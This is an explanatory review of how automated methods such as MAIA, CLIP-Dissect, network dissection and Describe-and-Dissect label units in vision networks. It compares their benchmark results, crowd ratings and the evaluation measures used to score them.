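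The programs can call several tools. One returns the 15 ImageNet images that activate the unit most, with the active regions highlighted. Another generates pictures from text with Stable Diffusion, and a third edits a generated picture according to an instruction. MAIA can run any of these pictures through the network to measure the activation and find where in the picture it occurs. It can also prompt a fresh copy of GPT-4V to describe the highlighted regions. The copy has no access to the earlier experiments, so MAIA's current hypothesis can't influence its answer.

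The instructions tell MAIA to list several hypotheses, both general and specific, and to keep experimenting until it has proved or disproved them all. It then writes a long description and a short label. If the unit responds to unrelated things, MAIA should list each of them.

In one published example, MAIA tested whether a unit responds to bow ties. MAIA often begins with the real images, which can suggest a first guess such as "bow ties" without showing whether the wearer matters. It therefore generated one image of a bow tie on a pet and another of a bow tie on a child. High activation on both would support "bow ties", while high activation on the pet alone would suggest something like "dressed-up animals". MAIA can then replace the bow tie with a plain shirt to test whether the bow tie itself causes the response. If the activation falls, "bow ties" can stand as the final label, but if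 it stays high, the first guess was wrong. For another unit, MAIA added antelope horns to a horse, a combination unlikely to appear in any photo collection.

These experiments depend on the quality of the image tools. The editor sometimes removes the wrong object or changes too much of the picture. It handles removal requests such as "remove the bow tie" so badly that MAIA's instructions are to request replacements instead. If an edit fails and the bow tie is still there, the unit's activation stays high, which can mislead MAIA.

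### How well MAIA's labels predict activations

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 units from each of three networks. They also asked eight interpretability researchers to describe a quarter of the units with the same tools. These experts typically ran seven rounds of experiments per unit, and up to 39 for difficult ones.

For each unit, GPT-4 took three labels, from MAIA, MILAN and the experts. For each label, it wrote seven prompts for pictures that should activate the unit and seven for pictures that shouldn't, which gave a shared pool of 42 prompts. A second copy of GPT-4 then chose the seven prompts that fitted each label best and the seven that fitted it worst, and DALL-E 3, another image generator, made the pictures. A good label should produce a large difference in activation between the two groups. The shared pool helps expose incomplete labels. If a unit responds to trains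 and dogs but the label mentions only trains, some pictures of dogs may end up among the seven that shouldn't activate it.

The researchers later included CLIP-Dissect as well. These are the differences in average activation between the two groups of pictures:

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.57 | 2.23 | 2.17 | 2.81 |
| DINO (vision transformer) | 1.35 | 0.64 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
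| CLIP's ResNet-50 | 1.05 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 1.40 |

(MAIA's value for DINO uses an average recalculated from the results for each layer, because the published average doesn't match them.)

MAIA clearly beats MILAN on all three networks. On the two convolutional networks, it does about as well as CLIP-Dissect, which needs far less computation. CLIP-Dissect is slightly ahead in the table, but MAIA was slightly ahead once the researchers adjusted for some units having much larger activations than others. MAIA has a clear advantage over CLIP-Dissect only on DINO, and it comes mostly from one layer. CLIP-Dissect may also have been at a slight disadvantage, since the pool of prompts apparently contained none based on its labels.

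In a separate test of whether the descriptions help people, participants read a description and chose which of four sets of images strongly activated the unit, so guessing would give 25%. With MAIA's descriptions they were right 79% of the time for ResNet-152, 67% for DINO and 65% for CLIP's network. With MILAN's they were right 66%, 48% and 57% of the time, and with the experts' 85%, 81% and 70%. This is better evidence that the descriptions are useful than a test in which GPT-4 interprets the labels, but it covers only 25 units per network.

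The researchers also varied MAIA's tools. For CLIP's network, pictures chosen to match MAIA's labels had an average activation of 2.34 when MAIA could use only real images, 3.62 with pictures from Stable Diffusion and 4.34 with pictures from DALL-E 3. They conclude that better tools would improve MAIA further. But DALL-E 3 also made the test pictures, so MAIA may have gained partly from experimenting on pictures in the same style. Switching to DALL-E 3 didn't help on DINO.

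### Units with a known function

Nobody knows the correct description of a real hidden unit, so Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial units. Each is a detector that finds objects matching a text description and outputs its confidence as the activation. Some units detect one thing, such as stripes, some detect either of two things, such as trains or instruments, and some detect one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

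MAIA examined these units in the same way as real ones. Crowdworkers then saw the true function and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched it better. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of trials and to the human experts' in 53%. They preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's in 83%.

This is the most direct evidence that MAIA can find the right answer. But the researchers included only functions that the detector could handle reliably, which ruled out edges, for example, and the wheel-and-spoke pattern that flower petals share with bicycle wheels. Real units often respond to such patterns and can also respond weakly to many other things. MAIA's near-tie with the experts may therefore not carry over to real units. The experts did better than MAIA at helping people predict activations in all three real networks.

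### Finding units that ignore the background

In one practical test, MAIA had to find units that recognise a dog breed whatever the background. The network had learned to classify four breeds from pictures in which each breed usually appeared in one setting, such as snow or a beach. The test pictures changed the pairings. From the 50 most informative units, MAIA selected 22 that it judged to respond to a single breed in any setting, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on those units alone:

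| Units used | Accuracy on the changed pairings |
|---|---|
| All 512 units of the original network | 73.1% |
| The 50 most informative | 77.9% |
| 22 chosen at random from the 50 | 70.5% |
| 23 chosen from MILAN's descriptions | 78.6% |
| 23 chosen from GPT-4V's descriptions of the top images | 69.0% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

The last two rows aren't quite a fair test of what experiments add, even though MAIA runs on GPT-4V, because the two methods had different tasks. MAIA's instructions specified exactly what to look for, including that a good unit must respond to its breed across different settings. GPT-4V only described the images, and the researchers then picked the units whose descriptions mentioned dogs. Some of the gap comes from this difference, since a description of the top images can't show whether a unit would respond to the same dog in another setting. MAIA could test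 this by generating the images it needed.

### Cost and reliability in a replication

Oikarinen and colleagues ran MAIA with GPT-4o, a newer and cheaper model than GPT-4V. They paid about $65 to describe 100 units of a ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 units of a vision transformer. At that rate, describing all 2,048 units in the ResNet's last group of layers would cost about $1,300. On the first run, MAIA returned no description for about 10 of the ResNet's units and 20 of the transformer's, and the prices include a second attempt at these.

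They also tried three open vision-language models. The models couldn't reliably write working code, accepted only one image at a time and lost track of the images when the instructions were long. Rott Shaham and colleagues had seen similar problems with LLaVA-Next and Gemini 1.0 Pro. After one experiment on a picture of a dog, Gemini reported a result for a picture of a cat, though it had never generated such a picture. Both sets of tests used models that are now old. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor to MAIA that uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and can reuse variables from its earlier experiments.

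Describe-and-Dissect is easier to run on open models, because its language model only has to summarise captions. Oikarinen and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with a small version of Llama 3.1 because the older Llama 2 had done better than GPT-3.5 in the original tests.

### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, applied the same idea to real neurons. They studied 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the macaque cortex, and 205 in V4, which responds to more complex features. Because they could not show a monkey a million pictures, they used a "digital twin", a network trained on recordings to predict each neuron's response.

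The digital twin processed 1.2 million ImageNet images, and the researchers kept the 15 with the highest predicted response and the 15 with the lowest. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each, then used the captions to write a short hypothesis about what excites and what suppresses the neuron. An image generator turned the hypothesis into new images, and the digital twin predicted the neuron's responses to them.

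For 96.1% of V4 neurons, the pictures meant to excite the neuron produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images. Random images did so for about 10% of neurons. The pictures meant to suppress a neuron worked for 97.6% of neurons in V4 but only 56% in V1, perhaps because the simple patterns that suppress V1 neurons are hard to describe in words.

These results are impressive, but the method uses the same digital twin to select the original images and evaluate the new ones, so the test can't reveal the twin's errors about a neuron. The method also generates each hypothesis once and never revises it, which makes it closer to Describe-and-Dissect than to MAIA. A description can pass the test even if it covers only part of what excites the neuron.

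### Naming a few concepts in AnyBottle

One way to make MAIA more practical is to use it on fewer units, as *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) does. *AnyBottle* builds classifiers that base each decision on a limited set of concepts that people can inspect. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features. The method starts with a conventional classifier as a teacher and repeatedly adds the feature that best explains what the current selection still gets wrong. One added feature responded to toothed chains and helped with recognising chainsaws, and another responded to small spheres and helped with golf balls.

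For a dataset with ten easily distinguished classes, 34 features were enough. Naming them at the prices in the replication would cost $22 to $39, compared with at least $5,300 for all 8,192. Stammer and colleagues argue that a MAIA-style agent is worth the extra cost per concept because it can test, for instance, whether a feature tracks colour or shape, which CLIP-based matching can't do.

They did not verify the names, however, and they recommend that a person check them. Checking by hand is realistic for 34 concepts but less so for the 447 that AnyBottle needed to classify skin lesions, where a wrong name could also do more harm.

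### The risk of descriptions that are too narrow

An agent that designs its own experiments can stop too early. Rott Shaham and colleagues show a case in which MAIA generated an underwater picture that activated a unit more than any of the real images had. MAIA then stopped experimenting and wrote a description that fitted this one picture. The researchers call this confirmation bias and say MAIA still needs human supervision.

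MAIA's instructions probably make the problem worse. They call for a "very specific" description and give "dogs running on the grass" as an improvement on "dog". They also tell MAIA to update its hypotheses only if the new activations are higher than before. An agent that follows this rule will move towards the picture that activates the unit most and may ignore others that activate it almost as much.

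Describe-and-Dissect has a similar weakness. Suppose a unit responds to all dogs but most strongly to Dalmatians. Pictures of Dalmatians will rank above pictures of assorted dogs, so the selection step will choose "Dalmatian" over "dog".

In MAIA's defense, its own tools can expose the mistake. To check the underwater description, MAIA could have generated the same subject on land or edited the water out of the picture. If the unit had still activated strongly, that would have shown the description was too narrow. In the dog breed experiment, where the instructions required tests in different settings, MAIA often tried all four breeds against several backgrounds. MAIA also leaves a record of its experiments, so a person can see when it skipped an obvious test.

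This reply is sound but limited, because MAIA's general instructions already ask for tests of both broad and specific hypotheses, and in the underwater case MAIA stopped without running them. Results from agents that study language models are also mixed. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports an improvement over one-shot explanations, while Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, found none. In vision, Oikarinen and colleagues found that descriptions from both MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect tended to be too specific to cover a unit's weaker activations.

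## How far free-text descriptions agree with segmentation-based labels

Unit 483 in the second-to-last layer of a scene classifier has two published labels, "water" from Network Dissection and "kayaking" from CLIP-Dissect. Whether they agree depends on how agreement is defined.

### Same word, similar meaning, same images

The strictest test is whether both methods return the same word. It is easy to apply, but it counts "sofa" and "couch" as a disagreement. A looser test compares meanings by using a language model to turn each label into a vector, then taking the cosine between the vectors. Synonyms score high on this test, but so do words that tend to occur together, such as "kayaking" and "water". A third test measures whether two labels pick out the same images, by dividing the number of probing images that fit both labels by the number that fit either.

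Suppose a probing set has 1,000 photographs with water in them, and 50 of these show kayaking. The labels "water" and "kayaking" then overlap in only 5% of these images. But if the unit's ten top images all show kayaks on rivers, both labels fit all ten, and choosing between them requires other pictures, such as empty lakes. If empty lakes activate the unit, "kayaking" is too narrow; otherwise, "water" is too broad. Network dissection shows that the unit's active pixels overlap with water more than with any other concept in Broden. This doesn't rule out "kayaking", because the unit may respond to water only when there is a boat on it.

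Oikarinen and Weng show labels from both methods for many other units. The first three rows below come from the same layer as unit 483, and the last two from an early layer of an ImageNet classifier. The last column is a judgement based on what the words mean, not a measurement.

| Network dissection | CLIP-Dissect | Same word? | Similar meaning? | Same images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attic | attic | yes | yes | yes |
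| bathroom | bathroom | yes | yes | yes |
| car | chevrolet | no | yes | only some cars are Chevrolets |
| lined | stripes | no | yes | mostly |
| veined | snorkeling | no | no | few |

MILAN described the car unit as "vehicles", so three methods named the same thing at three levels of detail. Most people would call that agreement, although no two labels match. The labels "veined" and "snorkeling" for another unit may also have a common cause, because MILAN's description of it mentions fluorescent blue and green objects, and both leaves with visible veins and underwater scenes often have those colours. Labels from human and model masks sometimes disagreed for the same reason, when the list had no word for a visual pattern and each method assigned a different object label.

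These examples probably make agreement look more common than it is, because Oikarinen and Weng chose units with especially high scores.

### Output units with known names

Oikarinen and Weng also compared CLIP-Dissect with network dissection on output units, where the class name is the correct answer. They used a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a dataset with 365 class names, 267 of which are also on Broden's list. Both methods used Broden's images and concepts. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the 267 units correctly, and network dissection named 44% correctly.

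Oikarinen and Weng regard this test as favourable to network dissection, because that method uses Broden's human labels and CLIP-Dissect does not. But the test also puts network dissection at a disadvantage, because the method compares Broden's segmentation masks with a unit's active region, and output units have no such region.

The percentages also don't determine how often the methods agree with each other. Of the 267 units, CLIP-Dissect labeled 155 correctly and network dissection 117. Both must have been right on at least 5 units (155 + 117 − 267), and they must have disagreed on at least 38, since CLIP-Dissect was right on 38 more. The rate of exact agreement could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 86%.

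The methods differ less when labels are scored by how similar they are in meaning to the class name. The average similarity was 0.70 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.67 for network dissection, where a correct answer scores 1. If these averages cover the same 267 units, the wrong answers averaged 0.29 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.41 for network dissection, so network dissection's mistakes, though more frequent, were closer in meaning to the class names.

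Exact matching is pointless for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet because Broden lacks the class names. The network has 118 output units for dog breeds, and network dissection can label them no more specifically than "dog". Oikarinen and Weng therefore measured only similarity of meaning, using two text encoders. The row for Describe-and-Dissect comes from *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, which used the same measures.

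| Method | Images | Concepts | Similarity (MPNet) | Similarity (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | Broden | Broden | 0.295 | 0.693 |
| MILAN | ImageNet | free text | 0.279 | 0.708 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | Broden | 0.420 | 0.739 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 20,000 words | 0.395 | 0.741 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 20,000 words | 0.526 | 0.790 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | ImageNet and Broden | free text | 0.459 | 0.760 |

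The missing class names explain only part of network dissection's low score, because CLIP-Dissect did clearly better even when limited to Broden's concepts. But CLIP-Dissect used ImageNet images, which lack the pixel labels that network dissection needs. The comparison didn't include a run of CLIP-Dissect with both Broden's images and Broden's concepts, so it can't separate the effect of the matching method from the effect of the images and concepts. The Places365 test does separate them, so it is better evidence for CLIP-Dissect.

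Neither test provides much evidence about hidden units, which may respond to a corner, a texture or several unrelated things instead of one named class. The last hidden layer may be a partial exception. Oikarinen and Weng found that its units tend to have labels similar to the classes they feed into most strongly, but the relationship is weak. The correlation between a connection's weight and the similarity of the unit's label to the class name was 0.12 across all 2 million connections and 0.26 among the 50,000 with the largest weights.

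They also tested labels from that layer directly. For each image, they found the hidden unit that contributed most to the network's answer, took its label, and guessed the class whose name was closest in meaning. The guess was right for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.4% with network dissection's and 2.3% with MILAN's. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Low scores are expected because the unit that contributes most may detect something other than the class. The test also favors labels that resemble ImageNet class names, so Broden's missing names put network dissection at a disadvantage here too.

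### Closeness to human descriptions

The closest thing to a correct description of a hidden unit is one written by a person. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* compares three methods with the annotators' descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS, using four classifiers. MILAN had BERTScores of 0.31 to 0.38, network dissection 0.21 to 0.25, and the logical formulas of Mu and Andreas 0.01 to 0.03.

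Taken literally, the last figures would mean that the formulas resemble the annotators' descriptions hardly more than unrelated sentences do. That is hard to believe, since Mu and Andreas judged most of their formulas meaningful. Wording explains at least some of it. BERTScore takes account of both the label's words (precision) and the human description's words (recall). Suppose a person wrote "heads of dogs". With invented similarities between words, three labels that all mention dogs might score as follows, where the last column rescales the score with a baseline of 0.45:

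| Label | Precision | Recall | Score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog heads | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| dog | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| dog OR cat AND NOT grass | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.04 |

The single word's score drops a little because nothing in it matches "heads". The formula's score drops far more because "OR", "AND", "NOT" and "grass" match nothing in the human description, even though "NOT grass" might accurately describe the unit.

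Hernandez and colleagues give two reasons why single words beat the formulas. The first is the formulas' length. The search could use up to three concepts with no penalty for length, so there was usually no reason for it to stop at one. The second is vocabulary. Network dissection got its masks from several segmentation models that together covered many concepts, while the formulas used only the concepts in ADE20K. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to wording.

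The comparison between MILAN and network dissection has similar problems. MILAN was trained on descriptions from the same pool of annotators it was scored against, so it had learned their style as well as their vocabulary. Network dissection was run without its texture concepts, which probably hurt its results most in early layers. Even so, for the two ResNets, network dissection's labels were more similar to the annotators' descriptions than those descriptions were to each other (0.25 and 0.22 against 0.21 and 0.17).

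Better evidence on wording comes from the researchers behind Describe-and-Dissect, who compared three methods with MILANNOTATIONS on 103 units of a ResNet-152. Network dissection was not among them, but CLIP-Dissect also returns single words. The BERTScores here are not rescaled, so they are all high:

| Measure | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect | "depictions" for every unit | Annotators with each other |
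|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.848 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.770 | 0.739 | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| MPNet similarity | 0.139 | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.250 | 0.122 |

CLIP-Dissect's single-word labels score worst of the three methods on BERTScore and best on MPNet similarity, which exactly reverses the ranking of all three. Both measures compare the same labels with the same human descriptions, so the reversal is due entirely to the choice of measure. That choice could also explain a good deal of MILAN's lead over network dissection, though nobody has measured how much.

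### What the "depictions" result does to the benchmark

Describing every unit as "depictions" scores higher than all three methods on every measure when averaged over the four layers. In the last layer alone, Describe-and-Dissect does better than this constant description on BERTScore (0.854 against 0.848) and marginally better on CLIP similarity. The constant description scores this well although Bai and colleagues had tried to make the benchmark more reliable by keeping only units for which at least two of the three annotators had written similar descriptions.

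Bai and colleagues conclude that MILANNOTATIONS is too unreliable to serve as ground truth when comparing methods. They argue that its annotators disagree too much, which favours vague words over specific ones.

That conclusion seems right for this way of scoring. If a word that carries no information about any unit gets the top score, a lead of a few hundredths doesn't show that a method describes units better. But the annotations may still be useful. One could score each description against its own unit's annotations and against those of other units, and count only the difference. "Depictions" would get no credit, because it fits every unit equally well. The BERTScore comparison between MILAN and network dissection has no such control.

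Other results favor network dissection over MILAN. Network dissection scored slightly higher in MPNet similarity to ImageNet class names and in a test of guessing an image's class from a hidden unit's label. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that its labels tracked a late layer's activations better, with a correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.09 for MILAN. All three tests used an ImageNet network, which is a poor fit for the Broden vocabulary that network dissection uses. The case that MILAN's descriptions are more accurate therefore depends heavily on a benchmark that favors descriptions worded like the annotators'.

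### Crowdworkers' ratings of four methods

Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge the descriptions directly. For each unit, workers saw the ten images with the highest average activation and four descriptions, one from each method. They rated how far they agreed that each description accurately fitted most of the images, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), then picked the best one. Three workers judged each unit. The study covered four layers in each of two networks, with 200 units per layer in the ImageNet network and 50 per layer in the Places365 network.

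| Method | Mean rating, ImageNet network | Chosen as best | Mean rating, Places365 network | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

Describe-and-Dissect's lead is large and consistent across both networks. Careless workers are unlikely to explain it, since random answers would have made the four methods' results more similar. The researchers also discarded about a quarter of the responses because the worker's choice of best description was not among those they had rated highest.

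However, the design helps some methods more than others. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that images with the highest peak activation would probably have suited MILAN better. Network dissection was also at a disadvantage, because the evaluation measured whether a description fits the images and gave no extra credit for matching the regions where the unit is active. A longer description can also look more complete because it mentions several features of the same ten images, even if the unit responds to only one of those features.

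Free-text descriptions aren't always better than segmentation-based labels. MILAN produces phrases, but on the Places365 network they were rated below network dissection's single words. The label vocabulary also matters. CLIP-Dissect led network dissection by 0.53 points on the ImageNet network but by only 0.19 on the Places365 network, whose scenes and furnishings are well covered by Broden, the dataset that supplies network dissection's labels.

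The ratings don't measure agreement between the methods. A worker could give both "water" and "kayaking" a 5 for the same ten pictures.

### Colours and textures, species and activities

Free-text and segmentation-based labels differ most predictably by layer. In the MILANNOTATIONS descriptions of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, adjectives fall from 24% of the words for the first convolutional layer to 10% for the fifth, while nouns rise from 38% to 46%. Broden's colour and texture labels suit early layers, and its lack of labels for species and activities matters more in late ones.

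Bai and colleagues show labels from all four methods for units in the first two layer groups of a ResNet-50. Describe-and-Dissect used the small photographs in CIFAR-100 for this test.

| Network dissection | CLIP-Dissect | MILAN | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | yellow | yellow objects | yellow-themed flora and patterns |
| black | darkness | nothing | dark-themed imagery |
| veined | green | neon green | green-themed imagery |
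| grass | habitat | the edges of things | oceanic and celestial scenes |

The labels for the yellow unit agree about as closely as these methods allow, and network dissection's "yellow" is arguably the best of them, since nothing suggests that flora matters. For the green unit, network dissection's label, "veined", differs from the others, probably because Broden's examples of that texture include leaves. The labels in the last row don't agree in any sense, and that unit may have no clear meaning.

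Oikarinen and Weng say that network dissection is good at low-level concepts. Its masks help it avoid mistakes such as CLIP-Dissect's label "zebra" for stripes. But other results make this advantage less certain. In the original network dissection study, workers rejected most of the first-layer labels. CLIP-Dissect's evaluators gave its first-layer labels scores of 0.81 and 0.82 out of 1 in two networks, higher than for any later layer. The two studies used different networks and questions, so their results don't show which method is better at early layers.

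The advantage of an open vocabulary is clearer in late layers. CLIP-Dissect labeled randomly chosen hidden units with terms such as "graduating" and "nursery", and Broden has no equivalent label for many of the things that late units detect. CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection are closer on scenes, because Broden includes many of them and both methods can find "attic" and "bathroom". CLIP-Dissect's advantage on scenes comes mainly from the Places365 output units.

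A large vocabulary can also produce labels that are too specific. If any car activates a unit, "Chevrolet" is a worse label than "car", an error that can't occur with a short list that includes "car" but not "Chevrolet".

### The missing unit-by-unit study

No published study appears to have labelled the same hidden units with both types of method and reported how often the labels agree in any of the three senses. The evidence on hidden units is therefore indirect, consisting of how closely each method's labels match human descriptions, crowdworkers' ratings and selected examples.

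Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) come closest to comparing free-text descriptions with segmentation-based labels, in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*. They ran network dissection and CLIP-Dissect on the same ResNet-50 units to find out how much each method's labels depend on the choice of probing images. They made 100 new probing sets by sampling images from the original set with replacement, and labelled the units with each method once per set. For each unit, they then listed the most frequent labels until the list covered at least 95 of the 100 runs.

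Network dissection's labels were more stable and concrete than CLIP-Dissect's, which were more varied and often abstract, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". But CLIP-Dissect sometimes found a concept that network dissection missed, such as "birding" for unit 89. Yan and colleagues do not report how often the two methods' labels matched.

They suggest that network dissection may be more stable because it uses the location of the activity. The length of the concept list could be another reason, and their own mathematics supports this. For measures such as IoU, they show that the probability $p$ of picking the wrong concept in a single run satisfies

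$$p \le |C| \, e^{-\Delta^2 n / 4Q^2}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of concepts on the list, $n$ is the number of images, $\Delta$ is the best concept's lead over its nearest rival, and $Q$ is a constant that depends on the measure. CLIP-Dissect's usual list of 20,000 words is about 17 times as long as Broden's, which makes the bound 17 times as high. Near-synonyms have an even greater effect because they shrink $\Delta$, which is squared in the exponent. With "bird", "birds" and "birding" all on the list, a few different images could change the winner. The formula doesn't cover CLIP-Dissect's SoftWPMI score, but the same reasoning should apply. Some of the instability may therefore be harmless switching between words with nearly the same meaning.

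Stability also isn't accuracy. If the right concept is missing from Broden, network dissection can return the same wrong label in all 100 runs.

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, compared CLIP-Dissect with labels based on human annotations of which objects each image contains, but not on masks showing where the objects are. They trained a network to recognise ten types of scene from ADE20K and studied the 64 units of a late layer. For each unit, they divided the images into those that activated it and those that didn't, then searched about 2 million categories derived from Wikipedia for one that fit the first group and not the second. A label's score is the proportion of images that it sorts into the correct group.

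CLIP-Dissect gave the 64 units only 22 different labels. Dalal and colleagues report that the labels based on annotations had "a competitive edge" over those from CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4. This reverses the usual result on ImageNet networks, possibly because of the subject matter. The network classified kitchens, bedrooms and streets, and people had already listed the furniture, doors and windows in the pictures used to probe it. The study tested one layer of one small classifier, so it can't show how general the advantage is, but it suggests that human annotations are still hard to beat where they cover what the network was trained to recognise.

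## Should a description cover the strongest activations or all of them?

Crowdworkers shown a unit's ten most activating images preferred Describe-and-Dissect's labels to CLIP-Dissect's by a wide margin. But when *Beyond Top Activations* scored labels on weak activations as well as strong ones, CLIP-Dissect scored higher. The ranking therefore depends on which activations the evaluation includes, and researchers disagree about which it should include.

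### What each view has in its favour

The images that activate a unit most are the clearest evidence of what it detects. Weak activations are harder to interpret. In La Rosa and colleagues' study, most of the lowest activation ranges got uninformative default labels, while none of the highest did. Strong activations also change the next layer's input more than weak ones do. And a person can look through 15 images in half a minute, which is how MILAN got its training data, but looking through 50,000 would take too long.

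However, ten images are only 0.02% of a probing set of 50,000. *CoSy* objects that they come from the extreme end of a unit's activation range and may misrepresent the rest. One ResNet-50 unit, for example, responds to both trains and invertebrates. If its ten strongest images happened to show only trains, the description "trains" would fit all ten but omit the unit's response to invertebrates.

The top images are enough to show what a unit detects best. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, argue that a description should approximate the whole function from input to activation, so that a reader can tell which images activate the unit and which don't. This is the better standard for anyone who plans to act on a description. Switching off a unit removes its weak responses along with its strong ones, so a researcher who removes a "text" unit needs to know what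 else it responds to.

### A dog unit with the label "dalmatian"

Suppose a probing set has 1,000 images, including 100 of dogs, 10 of which are dalmatians. A unit has an activation of 1 on every dog image and 0 on all the others. The correct label is "dog", but a method returns "dalmatian". This label's score depends on the measure used to evaluate it.

One common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random image that fits the label activates the unit more than a random image that doesn't, with ties counting as half. Of the 990 images without a dalmatian, 900 don't activate the unit and 90 show other dogs, which activate it as much as dalmatians do. The AUC is therefore (900 + 45) / 990 ≈ 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

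The IoU, computed over whole images instead of pixels, is far lower, at 0.10. Ten images both fit the label and activate the unit, and 100 do at least one.

The correlation score uses the activation $a_i$ for each image and a value $c_i$ that is 1 if the image fits the label and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\rho = \frac{\overline{ac} - \bar{a}\,\bar{c}}{\sigma_a \sigma_c}$$

Bars stand for averages over all images and $\sigma$ for standard deviations. Here the numerator is 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.0995, so the correlation is 0.30. The correct label, "dog", would score 1 on all three measures.

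In the reverse case, a unit responds only to the 10 dalmatians among the 100 dogs, and a method labels it "dog". All ten of its top images show dogs, so anyone who checks only those will accept the label, even though the unit does not respond to the other 90 dogs.

| Measure | Dog unit, label "dalmatian" | Dalmatian unit, label "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active images that fit the label | 10% | 100% |
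| Share of the label's images that activate the unit | 100% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| IoU | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Correlation | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The dog unit is easy to label from the images that activate it, because it responds equally to all dogs. Suppose its activation were 1.2 for dalmatians and 1 for other dogs. The top ten images would then all show dalmatians, so both labels would fit all of them. Both labels would also have an AUC of 1. The difference between the average activation on images that fit the label and on those that don't would be 1.02 for "dog" and 1.11 for "dalmatian", so using this difference to choose a label would give the wrong one. The correlation would be 1.00 for "dog" and 0.36 for "dalmatian".

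### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two mistakes into tests of the measures. Both tests start with a label known to fit a unit, or the best label available, and a list of the images that show the concept. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the list, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random images until the list is twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad. Either change makes the label worse, so a reliable measure should give it a lower score.

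They ran both tests on 18 measures, using vision and language models and also idealised units that match a concept exactly. With every measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001. A measure passed if its score fell for over 90% of units in both tests, on real and idealised units alike. These are some of the results for real units:

| Measure | Where researchers use it | Score fell, missing labels | Score fell, extra labels |
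|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active images that fit (recall) | crowd ratings of top images | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Share of the label's images that activate the unit (precision) | tests with generated images | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC, as defined above | INVERT, CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Difference in average activation | CoSy, MAIA | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Weighted PMI | MILAN, CLIP-Dissect | 95.9% | 58.8% |
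| Correlation of ranks (Spearman) | language models | 64.1% | 49.2% |
| IoU | network dissection | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | Linear Explanations | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only five of the 18 passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and AUPRC. The F1-score always ranks labels in the same order as IoU, and AUPRC is a relative of AUC designed for rare concepts. Weighted PMI was borderline, since it passed with some settings and failed with others.

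Recall never falls when a label becomes broader, which explains the 0%. The label "thing" would get perfect recall for every unit. Most crowd studies of neuron descriptions, including those for CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect, measure recall.

Most of the other failures come from rare concepts. If a unit responds to exactly one image in 1,000, deleting half of those images from its label lowers the AUC only from 1 to 0.99975, because the images that never activated the unit far outnumber the deleted ones. The correlation drops from 1 to 0.71 and the IoU from 1 to 0.50. For idealised units active on more than a tenth of images, every measure except recall passed the extra-labels test, but many real units are active much less often.

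Random deletions and additions only crudely imitate real mistakes, since no method confuses dogs with a random set of other things. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories in place of random images, and got nearly identical results.

Passing is only a minimum requirement. In a second comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known concepts, such as the output units of classifiers. They scored every combination of unit and label with each measure and checked whether the correct combinations scored highest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best with 0.88, followed by cosine similarity with 0.87, AUPRC with 0.84 and IoU with 0.81. The difference in average activation scored 0.70, recall 0.67 and Spearman correlation 0.09. A weakness of cosine similarity is that, unlike correlation,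 it changes if a constant is added to all of a unit's activations.

Spearman correlation fails because it gives every image equal weight. It replaces activations with ranks, so the order of thousands of barely active images dominates the score. Ordinary correlation gives most weight to images on which the activation is far from its average, and for a unit that is usually near zero, those are mainly the images that activate it strongly. A good measure therefore has to include weak activations but give them less weight than strong ones.

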